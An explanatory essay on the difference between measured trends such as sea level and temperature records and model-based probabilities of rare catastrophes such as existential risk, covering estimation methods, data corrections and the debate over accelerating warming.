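# Measured trends and estimated probabilities of rare catastrophes: what each shows and how to act on it

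## Two kinds of evidence about danger

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and it uses two kinds of evidence. A *measured trend*, such as the warming of the atmosphere, is a change over time in a repeatedly observed quantity, reported with a stated uncertainty. A *model-based probability* is an estimate of the chance of an event, based on assumptions about how it could happen rather than on a count of past events, usually because there have been few or none. Most estimates for nuclear war or for a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) are of this kind, as are the accident rates that engineers calculate for nuclear reactors.

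Of the two claims below, the one about climate change rests largely on measurement and the one about technology largely on guesswork. Other claims about these subjects often don't divide so neatly.

The rise in sea level is a measured trend. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average level of the world's oceans rose by 229.6 millimetres between 1901 and 2025, with a "very likely" range of 178.6 to 280.6 millimetres. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses "very likely" to mean a chance of at least 90%.

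The other claim comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century is about one in six. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of such estimates, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) quotes Ord's caveat that the numbers aim at "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability", and adds that they involve some guesswork.

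### Four differences that come apart

The most obvious difference is that the sea has already risen, while the catastrophe may or may not happen. But a projection of sea level in 2100 is also about the future, so tide gauges can't confirm it today.

Sea level can also be observed more directly than the chance of an existential catastrophe, which no instrument measures. Tide gauges and satellites record the height of the water, though even these observations are not entirely direct. Forster and colleagues used satellite records with the seasonal cycle removed and a correction for the slow movement of the Earth's crust since the last ice age. They averaged three such records and joined the result to a tide-gauge series that ends in 1993.

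Sea level can also be measured again every year, so a mistaken trend would tend to show up, as does a change of pace. The rise was 2.65 millimetres a year for 1993–2011 and 4.75 for 2012–2025, according to the World Meteorological Organization's yearly report, *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026). The organization's next update had sea level at its highest on record, according to *WMO State of Climate 2026 gives new meaning to phrase "off the charts"* (2026), from the Emirati news agency WAM. The end of civilization can't be observed repeatedly. Nobody can verify theories about the end of the world by experiment, or at least "not more than once", as the astronomer Carl Sagan said in a remark that opens Rowe and Beard's *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018).

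Finally, people understand some mechanisms much better than others. Sea level rises because seawater expands as it warms and melting land ice adds to it. The mechanics of an asteroid strike are clearer still. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a chance of about 1 in 120,000 that one of that size will hit the Earth in the coming century. Nobody alive has witnessed such an impact, but few people would call this estimate a guess. A trend can also be measured repeatedly before its explanation is settled. Forster and colleagues find that the Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the energy arriving from the Sun and the energy leaving, was about 40% higher in 2013–2025 than in 2006–2018. That is more than climate scientists expected, and they are still working out why.

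Ord's one-in-six estimate does badly on all four counts, so it is useful as an extreme case but not as a typical example of a calculated risk.

### The vocabulary

A *frequency* is the share of cases in which something happened. A bus that was late on 12 of 60 mornings was late with a frequency of 0.2. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A juror may hold a credence of 0.8 that the defendant is guilty, although the crime happened only once. Credences are subjective but not arbitrary. On the usual (Bayesian) account, a person starts with a prior, the credence held before seeing the evidence, and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of evidence, but there is very little evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened, so a credence about one depends heavily on the prior.

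Frequencies have their own weakness, because they depend on the choice of *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. An insurer pricing a policy for a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons could look up the death rate for 60-year-olds, for smokers or for runners, and would get three different answers. Intuitively, the right class is the one that takes in all the relevant evidence, but Hájek (2023) points out in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that it is unclear which evidence is relevant without already appealing to probabilities.

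Uncertainty comes from *randomness* and from *ignorance* (risk analysts say "aleatory" and "epistemic"). The next roll of a fair die is random, so nobody can predict it, however well they know the die. Not knowing whether the die is loaded is ignorance, and a few hundred rolls would settle the question. Better instruments also reduce ignorance. The range around the estimated sea level rise since 1901 is about 22% either side of the central figure, compared with about 4% for the rise since 1993, when the satellite record begins.

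A *confidence interval* is a range computed from data by a method that would catch the true value in a stated share of repetitions. A pollster who reports 52% support, with a 95% interval from 49% to 55%, is using a method that misses about one time in twenty. Other ranges look similar but have a different basis. WMO estimates that 2025 was 1.43 ± 0.13 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average, and that range reflects the limits of measurement. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, "with 90% confidence", that the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia lies between 0.001% and 7%, a 7,000-fold range. That range reflects how unsure the analysts were about what to put into their model, not data from repeated wars.

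The *tail* is the extreme, improbable end of a range of possible outcomes. For example, the few adults taller than 2.1 metres are in the upper tail of the distribution of heights. Catastrophes are in the tails, where there is the least data.

### From a yearly rate to a century

Some sources give risks per year and others per century, so a conversion is needed before anyone can compare them. Suppose an event happens at a constant average rate of λ per year, and that its happening or not in one stretch of time has no bearing on the next. Cut a period of t years into n short slices. The chance of getting through one slice without the event is about 1 − λt/n, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−λt) as the slices shrink. The probability of at least one event is whatever is left:

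P = 1 − exp(−λt)

At a constant rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 9.5%. Multiplying 1 in 1,000 by 100 gives 10%, which is close enough. This shortcut fails at higher rates. At 1 in 100 a year, it gives 100%, but the true figure is about 63%.

For accidental nuclear war, the formula converts the low estimate of 0.001% a year to 0.1% a century, and the high estimate of 7% a year to 99.9%. Rowe and Beard worry that policymakers will see such a wide range, conclude that nobody knows anything, and drop the subject. They argue that an upper estimate that stays high as evidence accumulates is itself a reason for attention. That seems right when the evidence keeps the estimate high, but less so when analysts lacked evidence that could lower it.

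The constant rate is an assumption too, and it suits some hazards better than others. A study that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites uses the survival record of the genus *Homo* to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions probably do occur at a roughly steady long-run rate, though modern societies may not be as hardy as early humans were. Ord's one in six would be about 1 in 550 a year if spread evenly over the century. But most of that risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and there is no reason to expect the danger from a changing technology to be the same in 2030 as in 2090.

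### Where probabilities of unprecedented events come from

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed ways to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. They collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted the methods, including some that nobody had yet applied to such hazards, into ten types. They defined these hazards broadly, to include human extinction, the collapse of civilization and the major catastrophes that people associate with either.

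A few of the claims rest on argument alone, and the best known of these arguments is the doomsday argument. If you are a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, there is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5%, so future births will probably number no more than 19 times those so far. Estimates from different versions of the argument range from a less than 2.5% chance that humanity dies out within the next 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it dies out within the next century.

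A larger group extrapolates from events that have happened. One way is to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution and calculate the chance of an event bigger than any on record. The result depends heavily on the shape. Suppose one event in ten exceeds size 10. Under one common assumption, a power law, one in a hundred might exceed size 100; under another, an exponential distribution, only one in ten billion would. Another way is to break the catastrophe into a chain of more familiar steps and multiply their probabilities. Researchers did this for experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous, multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then gets past containment. The multiplication is easy to check, but people can still disagree about the inputs. Beard and colleagues found two teams that had applied this same simple model to the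 same risk and reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Fault trees are a more careful version of the same idea. The analyst starts from the failure and works backwards through everything that could cause it, joining causes with "and" where all of them must occur and with "or" where any one is enough. The nuclear war estimate above came from a fault tree. Fault trees are poor at representing causes that affect one another. Bayesian networks, an extension of the method, can represent them, but as of 2020 nobody had applied these networks to existential risk. Other researchers adapt large existing models of the climate or of epidemics. These models contain a great deal of tested science, but their builders seldom designed them for extremes, and it can be hard to tell whether a catastrophic result reflects a real danger or a fault in the model.

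Of the 66 sources in the survey, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, meaning somebody's judgment with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. That included every source on AI. Some sources give one person's view, and others take the median of a group. Multiplying a group's median estimates can give a different answer from the median of its members' overall probabilities. For example, if three experts put the chance of some technology arriving at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the chance of disaster if it does arrive at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the two medians multiply to 0.25. But the experts' own overall probabilities are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, with a median of 0.09.

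Researchers use more structured methods to try to improve the judgments before combining them. In the Delphi technique, experts answer in several rounds and see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons between rounds. Weighted methods count answers more heavily when they come from people who did well on test questions, though it isn't obvious that skill at forecasting next year's events carries over to forecasting human extinction. Prediction markets let people bet on outcomes, but nobody who bet on human extinction could collect their winnings if it happened.

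Careful questioning can change what experts are willing to consider. When the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, they disputed that it could ever happen. He asked for a fundamental reason why not, and had them work out what such a disease would have to be like. All but one then reached a reasonable consensus. The other still thought it impossible, but now gave the reason that public health measures would always stop it.

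Beard and colleagues rated each method on its rigour, its handling of uncertainty, its accessibility to small research groups, and the usefulness of its results for policy. The ratings are informal, and an asterisk marks the ones they were less sure of.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
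| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
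| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

In a 2020 reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox's survey, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) noted that the methods rated as giving better results were generally harder to use. Weighted opinion was an exception, rated both hard to use and poor. Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted the trade-off in their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), but thought the field could easily improve both the quality of its methods and their ease of use. Their survey partly supports this. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and few of those who published estimates had said whether they had done any.

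Baum also pointed out that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. The probability that a nuclear war destroys civilization, for example, is the probability of the war multiplied by the probability that such a war would do that much harm. The second probability is as contested as the first, because research teams disagree about how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and so about how badly harvests would fail. Two people who agree on how likely war is can therefore publish very different estimates of the risk of collapse.

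His last point was that an estimate of the risk matters only when it could change a decision. A precaution with no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, but most precautions cost something. A city may well pay for a sea wall because of a tide-gauge record, yet be reluctant to spend as much because a philosopher has put the chance of a catastrophe at one in six. Does the difference in evidence justify the difference in response?

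## How temperature and sea level trends are measured

Researchers calculate global temperature and sea level from millions of local readings, because no instrument measures either for the whole world. People took many of these readings for other purposes, such as forecasting the weather or bringing ships into harbour. Every step of the calculation can introduce an error that looks like a trend.

### From thermometers to a global average

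Before averaging temperatures across stations, researchers convert each station's readings to *anomalies*, which are differences from that station's own average for the same calendar month over a fixed set of years. Without this step, losing a station can shift the average even if the weather hasn't changed. Suppose a network has two stations, one in a valley that averages 15°C and one on a mountain that averages 5°C. If the mountain station closes, the network's average jumps from 10°C to 15°C. But if both places are half a degree warmer than usual, both anomalies are 0.5°C, and their average stays the same when one station closes. Anomalies also vary less from place to place than temperatures do. An unusually cold January on the mountain is usually a cold one in the valley too, so one station can represent a wide area around it.

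The calendar month matters because the world is warmest in July and August, when it is summer in the Northern Hemisphere, which has most of the land. *August 2026 was the warmest month ever recorded globally* (Copernicus Climate Change Service [C3S], 2026) gives an average of 16.96°C for that month, just above the 16.95°C of July 2023. October 2026 averaged only 15.35°C (WAM, 2026), yet it was the warmest October on record.

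Researchers next remove changes caused by how temperature was measured rather than by the weather. Stations move, sometimes from a town centre to an airport, and observers replace their instruments or change the hour at which they read them. In the United States, many volunteer observers switched from afternoon to morning readings during the twentieth century. A maximum thermometer reset on a hot afternoon can record the same heat again for the next day, which made the earlier readings too warm, so the switch created a false cooling in the record. To find such breaks, researchers subtract the records of neighbouring stations from one another. Weather that affects all the stations largely cancels out, so a sudden step at one station is easier to see. They then shift that station's earlier readings by the size of the step. The method works less well when a whole country changes its equipment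 at once, because the neighbouring records shift too.

Ocean readings need larger corrections. Sailors used to haul up seawater in buckets and measure its temperature, but water in a canvas bucket cools by evaporation. Later ships measured the water entering the engine room, which gives readings that are a little too warm, and today most readings come from buoys. The mix of methods changed abruptly in the Second World War. Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (2026), find fast warming before 1945 and slow warming after it, and think a warm bias in wartime readings probably explains both. Over the full record, corrections slightly reduce the warming trend, rather than creating it as some people suspect, because the ocean corrections raise early temperatures by more than the land corrections lower them.

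Researchers then divide the globe into cells and average the anomalies in each. HadCRUT5, the British dataset, uses cells of 5 degrees of latitude by 5 of longitude. A cell at 60° north covers half the area of one at the equator, so it counts half as much. Many cells, especially near the poles, have no thermometer. Leaving them out amounts to assuming they warm at the same rate as everywhere else, but the Arctic warms much faster. Most groups therefore estimate the missing values from the nearest readings, giving more weight to places whose temperatures have tended to rise and fall together. Others use a *reanalysis*, in which they run a weather forecasting model over past decades and keep correcting it with observations, including those from satellites.

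The last step is choosing a baseline. "Pre-industrial" usually means the average for 1850–1900. Industry already existed then, but this is the earliest period with enough thermometers for a global estimate. Some datasets start later, such as ERA5, the Copernicus reanalysis, which begins in 1940. To include them in its January announcement on 2025, WMO (2026) calculated each dataset's anomaly relative to 1981–2010, added 0.69°C (the IPCC's estimate of the warming between 1850–1900 and 1981–2010), and averaged the results. This gave 1.44°C for 2025, which WMO revised to 1.43°C in March.

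The margin of ±0.13°C combines an uncertainty of 0.12°C in the added 0.69°C with the spread among the datasets. If these errors are independent, so that their squares add, the spread contributes only about 0.05°C. Nearly all the uncertainty about how far 2025 was above pre-industrial therefore comes from the estimate of nineteenth-century temperatures. An error in that estimate would shift every recent year by the same amount, which would change the date at which the world crosses 1.5°C but not the measured rate of warming since 1980. The planet's actual temperature is known less precisely than its change. WMO's estimate for 2025 is 15.08°C, with a margin of about half a degree.

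### What the datasets disagree about

The year 2025 ranked third warmest in six of the eight datasets WMO used and second in the other two, NASA's GISTEMP and the British-American DCENT. In ERA5, 2025 was only 0.01°C cooler than 2023 but 0.13°C cooler than 2024, according to ECMWF's *2025 was the third-warmest year on record, Copernicus data show*. Different ways of estimating Arctic temperatures where measurements are missing can easily reverse a gap as small as the one between 2025 and 2023.

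The three warmest years in all eight datasets are 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the eleven warmest are 2015–2025. This agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate measurements would be, because the groups draw on many of the same stations, ships and buoys. It shows that the result doesn't depend on one group's processing, but a fault in the shared readings could affect every dataset. Other evidence, such as melting glaciers and the heat stored in the ocean, helps rule out such a fault.

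WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts January–September 2026 at about 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 average, a figure based on nine datasets (Mediafax, 2026). The 2026 average will probably rise by the end of the year because of a very strong El Niño, an occasional warming of the tropical Pacific that releases ocean heat to the air. October was 1.75°C above pre-industrial levels and the third month in a row above 1.5°C, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026), which summarizes the Copernicus bulletin. Copernicus estimates about a 20% chance that 2026 will match or exceed 2024, the warmest year on record.

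The 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, applies to a 20-year average, as Foster and Rahmstorf note, so one year above 1.5°C doesn't by itself breach it. ECMWF, the European forecasting centre that runs the Copernicus service, estimates long-term warming at about 1.4°C. The other 0.35°C of warming in October came from El Niño and other temporary variation.

### From tide gauges to satellites

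A traditional tide gauge is a float inside a vertical pipe on a harbour wall. A small hole lets water in slowly enough to damp the waves, and averaging over months removes most of the tides. The result is the height of the sea relative to the land, which also moves. Stockholm is still rising after the loss of the ice sheet that weighed it down in the last ice age, so its gauge shows the sea falling. Galveston, in Texas, is sinking, so its gauge shows a rise well above the global average. Researchers correct for land movement with models of how the Earth's crust rebounds and, in recent decades, with satellite positioning receivers near the gauges. Uneven coverage is harder to correct for. Gauges stand on coasts, and most of the long records come from Europe and North America, which is one reason the estimate for the whole period since 1901 is much less precise than the one since 1993.

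Satellites have measured sea level since 1993 with a radar altimeter, which sends a pulse straight down and times the echo. Tracking stations and positioning signals give the satellite's height, and subtracting its distance to the water gives the height of the sea surface. From an orbit about 1,300 kilometres up, the pulse's round trip takes roughly nine thousandths of a second, and a centimetre of sea level changes that time by about 67 trillionths of a second. Water vapour delays the pulse by more than that, so the satellite carries a second instrument to measure the vapour. Other corrections account for electrically charged air, waves, tides and air pressure. A single reading is still accurate only to within a few centimetres, but averaging the many readings a satellite collects in ten days reduces the error in the global mean to a few millimetres.

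Averaging doesn't correct for instrument drift, because drift makes all the readings wrong in the same direction. The first altimeter in the series drifted during the 1990s and made the early rise look too fast. Researchers found the error by comparing the satellite's readings with tide gauges. Correcting it lowered the early rate, which made it clearer that the rise had since sped up. Each new satellite first follows the old one along the same track for some months so that engineers can measure any offset between them. Analysts also add about 0.3 millimetres a year to the measured rate because the ocean floor is slowly sinking, which makes room for water that would otherwise raise the surface.

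WMO has published three pairs of rates within about a year. The first accompanied its *2025 set to be second or third warmest year on record* (2025), and the second was in the March 2026 report. *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (潘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports the latest pair, from WMO's November 2026 update. Dividing the change in rate by the time between the midpoints of the two periods gives a rough acceleration.

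| WMO edition | Earlier rate (mm a year) | Later rate (mm a year) | Implied acceleration (mm a year, each year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2.1 (1993–2002) | 4.1 (2016–2025) | 0.09 |
| March 2026 | 2.65 (1993–2011) | 4.75 (2012–2025) | 0.13 |
| November 2026 | 2.4 (1993–2002) | 3.9 (2017–2026) | 0.06 |

The sea is now rising by about 4 to 5 millimetres a year, which in all three editions is well over one and a half times the earlier rate. But the acceleration they imply differs by a factor of two, partly because of the choice of years and partly because of the weather. *State of the Global Climate 2025 Update for COP30* (2025) notes that natural variability may have caused a small drop in sea level in 2025. La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, tends to move rain from the ocean to the land, and the water takes a while to run back. By June, July and August 2026 the sea level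 had reached new highs. The early rate also changed, from 2.1 to 2.4 millimetres a year, between two editions that both cover 1993–2002. Nobody can have taken new measurements of those years, so the difference must come from the processing or the choice of data.

### How long a trend has to be

Temperature varies from year to year for reasons unrelated to any long-term trend. La Niña alone typically lowers the global average by 0.1 to 0.2°C, according to National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026). A straight line through a few years of data will therefore slope up or down partly by chance. The *standard error* of the slope is the typical size of that chance error, and the true slope usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. For n yearly values that scatter around the line by an amount σ, it is

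standard error = σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

With a scatter of 0.1°C, the standard error of the trend is about 0.021°C per decade for 30 years of data and 0.11°C per decade for ten years. The ten-year record has about five times the error because it has fewer points and they cover a shorter span.

The formula assumes that the scatter is independent from year to year. In practice, warm years tend to follow warm years, so ten years of data contain less information than ten independent readings. If neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.5, a common adjustment multiplies the standard error by √((1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5)), or about 1.7. The standard error is then 0.04°C per decade for a 30-year record and 0.19°C for a ten-year record. The adjustment works for long records but is too large for short ones. An exact calculation for ten years gives about 0.15°C per decade, still several times the 30-year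 error.

Since the 1970s the world has warmed by about 0.2°C per decade. A trend measured over 30 years has a standard error of 0.04°C per decade. The warming is five times that, so chance is a very poor explanation for it. A trend measured over ten years has a standard error of 0.19°C per decade, about as large as the warming rate itself, so one decade could easily show no warming and another twice the usual rate, even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

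In the early 2000s, some people argued that global warming had slowed or stopped, and they called this the "pause." Foster and Rahmstorf cite a detailed 2018 analysis that found the slowdown was never statistically significant. Many versions of the claim also started from 1998, which a strong El Niño had made unusually hot. A statistical test that treats the starting year as fixed in advance exaggerates the evidence if someone picked that year because it looked striking.

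Acceleration is harder to detect than a trend because it is the difference between two slopes, each with its own error. Suppose the warming rate rose from 0.2 to 0.36°C per decade. If each rate were estimated from a separate decade of data with a standard error of 0.19, the difference of 0.16 would have a standard error of about 0.27, too large to distinguish the increase from chance. Longer records and less scatter in the data both reduce this error.

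### Has warming accelerated?

In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (2024), Claudie Beaulieu and colleagues looked for a change in the rate of warming after the 1970s. With data up to 2023, they found none that passed the usual test, which allows a false alarm one time in twenty. Foster and Rahmstorf repeated the analysis with 2024 included and still found no change that passed.

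Foster and Rahmstorf then tried to reduce the scatter. Much of it has three natural causes, each measured separately: El Niño and La Niña, volcanic eruptions (which cool the planet by blocking sunlight), and small changes in the Sun's output. They fitted a smooth curve to the temperatures and checked how closely the remaining ups and downs followed each cause, allowing for a delay of some months. They subtracted the estimated effects, fitted a new curve to the result, and repeated the cycle until the adjustments barely changed. They did this for five datasets and tested the adjusted temperatures since 1970 in two ways.

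In one test, a steadily curving line fit better than a straight one, with over 98% confidence in all five datasets. The other test was for a single bend in the trend. A computer can nearly always find some year where a bend improves the fit, even in data that have none, so the researchers simulated many series with a constant trend and realistic scatter to see how large a bend appeared by chance. The bend in the adjusted data, in 2013 or 2014, was significant at over 99% confidence. Without the very hot years 2023 and 2024, confidence still reached 95% in two of the datasets but not in the other three.

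Both tests show that the rate has changed, but they give different current rates. The curved line gives 0.25 to 0.29°C per decade, depending on the dataset, and the bent line gives 0.34 to 0.42°C. Foster and Rahmstorf call these ranges incompatible and prefer the bent line because it better matches straight lines fitted to successive ten-year periods.

The climate scientist Nathan Lenssen thinks their methods are generally sound, but points out in *How robust is our accelerometer?* (2026) that nobody can remove El Niño's effects perfectly, and that the tests don't account for the error this leaves in the adjusted temperatures. The real confidence should therefore be lower than 98 or 99%, though nobody has shown by how much. In the climate models Lenssen examined, the average warming rate rises from 0.18°C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30°C in 2013–2025, so scientists would expect some acceleration.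 But individual simulations vary so much that the results for the two periods overlap. Richardson (2022) had raised a similar worry about understated errors, and estimated that robust detection of acceleration would be possible only from about 2026.

Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that others were cautious too, including Robert Lund, who worked on the 2024 study, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. Foster replied to Lenssen that estimates of the current rate range from 0.24 to 0.30°C per decade, and that nobody he knew still believed in the old rate of slightly below 0.2.

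Two papers from June 2026 take different approaches to detecting acceleration in global warming. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* argues that results in this field have repeatedly depended on the statistical model. It considers trends that steepen gradually, such as one proportional to t log(t), where t is time, and so have no abrupt change in slope to detect. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* looks at regions separately, using HadCRUT5 data up to early 2026. Acceleration appears earlier and more robustly in the regional data, especially at high latitudes, and the global average reaches similar confidence only later. If warming accelerates in some regions before others, averaging them can hide the change for a while.

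The best evidence for the acceleration may be ocean heat rather than the temperature record. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports from WMO's March assessment that the ocean takes up 91% of the heat that greenhouse gases trap, while warming of the air and surface accounts for only about 1%. Ocean heat is therefore a fuller measure of the warming than air temperature, and is less affected by El Niño. WMO's *State of the Climate* (2026) finds that the ocean warmed more than twice as fast in 2005–2025 as in 1960–2005. A plausible cause of the acceleration is that cleaner fuels and factories have reduced aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight, although Foster and Rahmstorf caution that the size of this effect is still uncertain.

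Warming seems likely to have accelerated, but by how much is unsettled. If long-term warming is 1.4°C now, a steady rate of 0.25°C per decade would bring it to 2°C in about 24 years, and 0.36°C per decade would do so in about 17 years. The dispute doesn't affect whether the world is warming, since even the lowest of these rates is higher than the average since the 1970s.

### The satellite record that showed no warming

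A long-running argument over satellite temperatures did bear on that question. Since late 1978, weather satellites have carried instruments that detect microwaves from oxygen in the air. The strength of the signal depends on temperature, so the instruments can measure the temperature of a deep layer of the atmosphere over nearly the whole globe, without the gaps between weather stations. In 1990 Roy Spencer of NASA and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville published the first global record from these data. It had no obvious trend over its first ten years. By 1995 it showed slight cooling, at 0.05°C per decade, while surface thermometers showed warming of 0.13°C per decade. People who doubted global warming often cited the satellites as the better evidence.

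In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel of Remote Sensing Systems found that Spencer and Christy had overlooked the satellites' gradual loss of height, caused by drag from the thin air at the top of the atmosphere. Spencer and Christy had isolated the lowest few kilometres of air by comparing the instrument's measurements looking nearly straight down with those towards the sides. As the satellites sank, the sideways angles changed, which produced a false cooling in the calculation. Correcting the error changed the trend from −0.05 to +0.07°C per decade.

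The time of day at which the satellites took measurements also drifted. One that crossed the equator at two in the afternoon when new might cross in the early evening some years later, when the air is cooler. Spencer and Christy had corrected for this, but in 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz showed that the correction had the wrong sign in the tropics. Spencer and Christy accepted the error, and their trend rose by about 0.035°C per decade, to 0.12°C. Mears and Wentz's figure was about 0.19°C. The two groups' trends still differ, but both show clear warming.

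The false result lasted for years even though the instruments were excellent and covered the whole globe. Few satellites were in orbit at any time, so a mistake in processing the data from one could shift the whole record, and the trend was small enough for a subtle error to reverse its sign. Researchers found the error because the satellite results disagreed with thermometer readings and another group was able to reprocess the raw data.

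### Models inside the measurements

The historian Paul Edwards argues in *A Vast Machine* (2010) that this dependence on processing is unavoidable. In his words, "without models, there are no data". Calculating a global temperature from scattered stations requires a model, meaning here any set of rules or equations for correcting readings and estimating the values between them. The rule for filling an empty Arctic cell is a model, and so is the formula that converts microwave measurements into temperatures. Edwards also describes how scientists keep investigating how old observations were made and reworking the results. The history of the climate is therefore never final, though its versions differ within fairly narrow limits. The revised sea level rate for 1993–2002 is a small example.

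Even if Edwards is right, a measured trend depends far less on models than a forecast for 2100 does, so it can be more reliable. The models behind the surface temperature record adjust readings that people took, and researchers can test them on data they already have. For example, they can leave out a station, estimate its temperature from its neighbours, and compare the estimate with the real reading. The range of plausible corrections is also small compared with the warming of about 1.4°C, whereas it was not small compared with the early satellite trend, which is why that record could be so misleading.

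A climate forecast depends on assumptions about future emissions and about how clouds and ice will respond to temperatures that no instrument has yet recorded. A forecast for 2100 can't yet be checked against readings. The ERA5 reanalysis shows the difference between measuring and forecasting because it uses a weather forecasting model. Observations correct the model every twelve hours, and the result closely matches thermometer readings. Without those corrections, the same model's predictions of daily weather lose nearly all their value after about two weeks.

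## What a measured trend leaves open

Average sea level has risen by about 23 centimetres since 1901. The record of that rise doesn't show what caused it, whether it will continue or how bad it could get. Scientists answer those questions with other evidence, which is strong for the cause, fairly strong for the next few decades and weak for the worst case.

### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and finally wrings its neck. Each meal was further evidence that another would follow, so the chicken had the most evidence on the morning it died. The story illustrates the *problem of induction*, which David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Past cases are a guide to the next one only if the future resembles the past. We can't justify that assumption by pointing out that it has always held, because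 that argument already assumes the future will resemble the past.

Philosophers still disagree about how to answer Hume, but in practice it helps to know why a pattern holds. A chicken that knew why farmers keep chickens would have expected the meals to stop. People learn about mechanisms from past cases too, so this still relies on induction, but it draws on a much wider set of cases. For example, physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide (CO2) absorbs infrared radiation, without using the temperature record. People who know the mechanism can also predict under what conditions a trend should continue or stop, which they can't do from a straight line through past temperatures. If greenhouse gases cause the warming, it should continue while their concentrations rise, and roughly stop once net CO2 emissions reach zero.

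### What caused the warming

*Attribution* means working out how much each possible cause contributed to an observed change. Researchers run a climate model with all the known influences on the climate since 1850, then again with only the natural ones, which are mainly volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun. They repeat each run many times from slightly different starting conditions, because the model's weather, like real weather, can warm or cool a decade by chance. Then they look for the combination of simulated patterns that best matches the observations:

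observed change = a × greenhouse gas pattern + b × pattern of other human influences + c × natural pattern + chance variation

If the plausible range for a excludes zero, the greenhouse gas pattern is present in the observations. If the range also includes one, the model has the size of the effect about right.

The method uses patterns because different causes warm different places. A brighter Sun would warm the atmosphere from top to bottom. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the upper stratosphere, tens of kilometres up, and satellites have recorded that cooling.

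In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC estimated that people had caused 1.07°C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. The observed warming was 1.06°C. The Sun and volcanoes contributed between −0.1 and +0.1°C, and chance variation between −0.2 and +0.2°C. The division among human causes is less certain. Greenhouse gases produced 1.0 to 2.0°C of warming, and other human influences, mostly aerosols, offset up to 0.8°C of that warming.

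Attributing the warming to people depends on models, because there is no second Earth without people to compare with ours. If the models understated the climate's slow natural swings, researchers would be too confident that people were responsible. But a natural swing large enough to explain the warming would have to draw its heat from the ocean, the only store big enough, and the ocean has been gaining heat.

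### Did earlier projections come true?

A model may match past temperatures partly because its builders adjusted it to match them, so projections published before the events are a fairer test. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming observed from each one's publication to 2017, or to its final year if that came sooner. Ten of the 17 were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four overestimated the warming and three underestimated it.

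A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because its authors misjudged future emissions. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues looked at warming relative to *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. Doubling CO2 produces a forcing of about 3.7, so

implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

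On this measure, 14 of the 17 passed.

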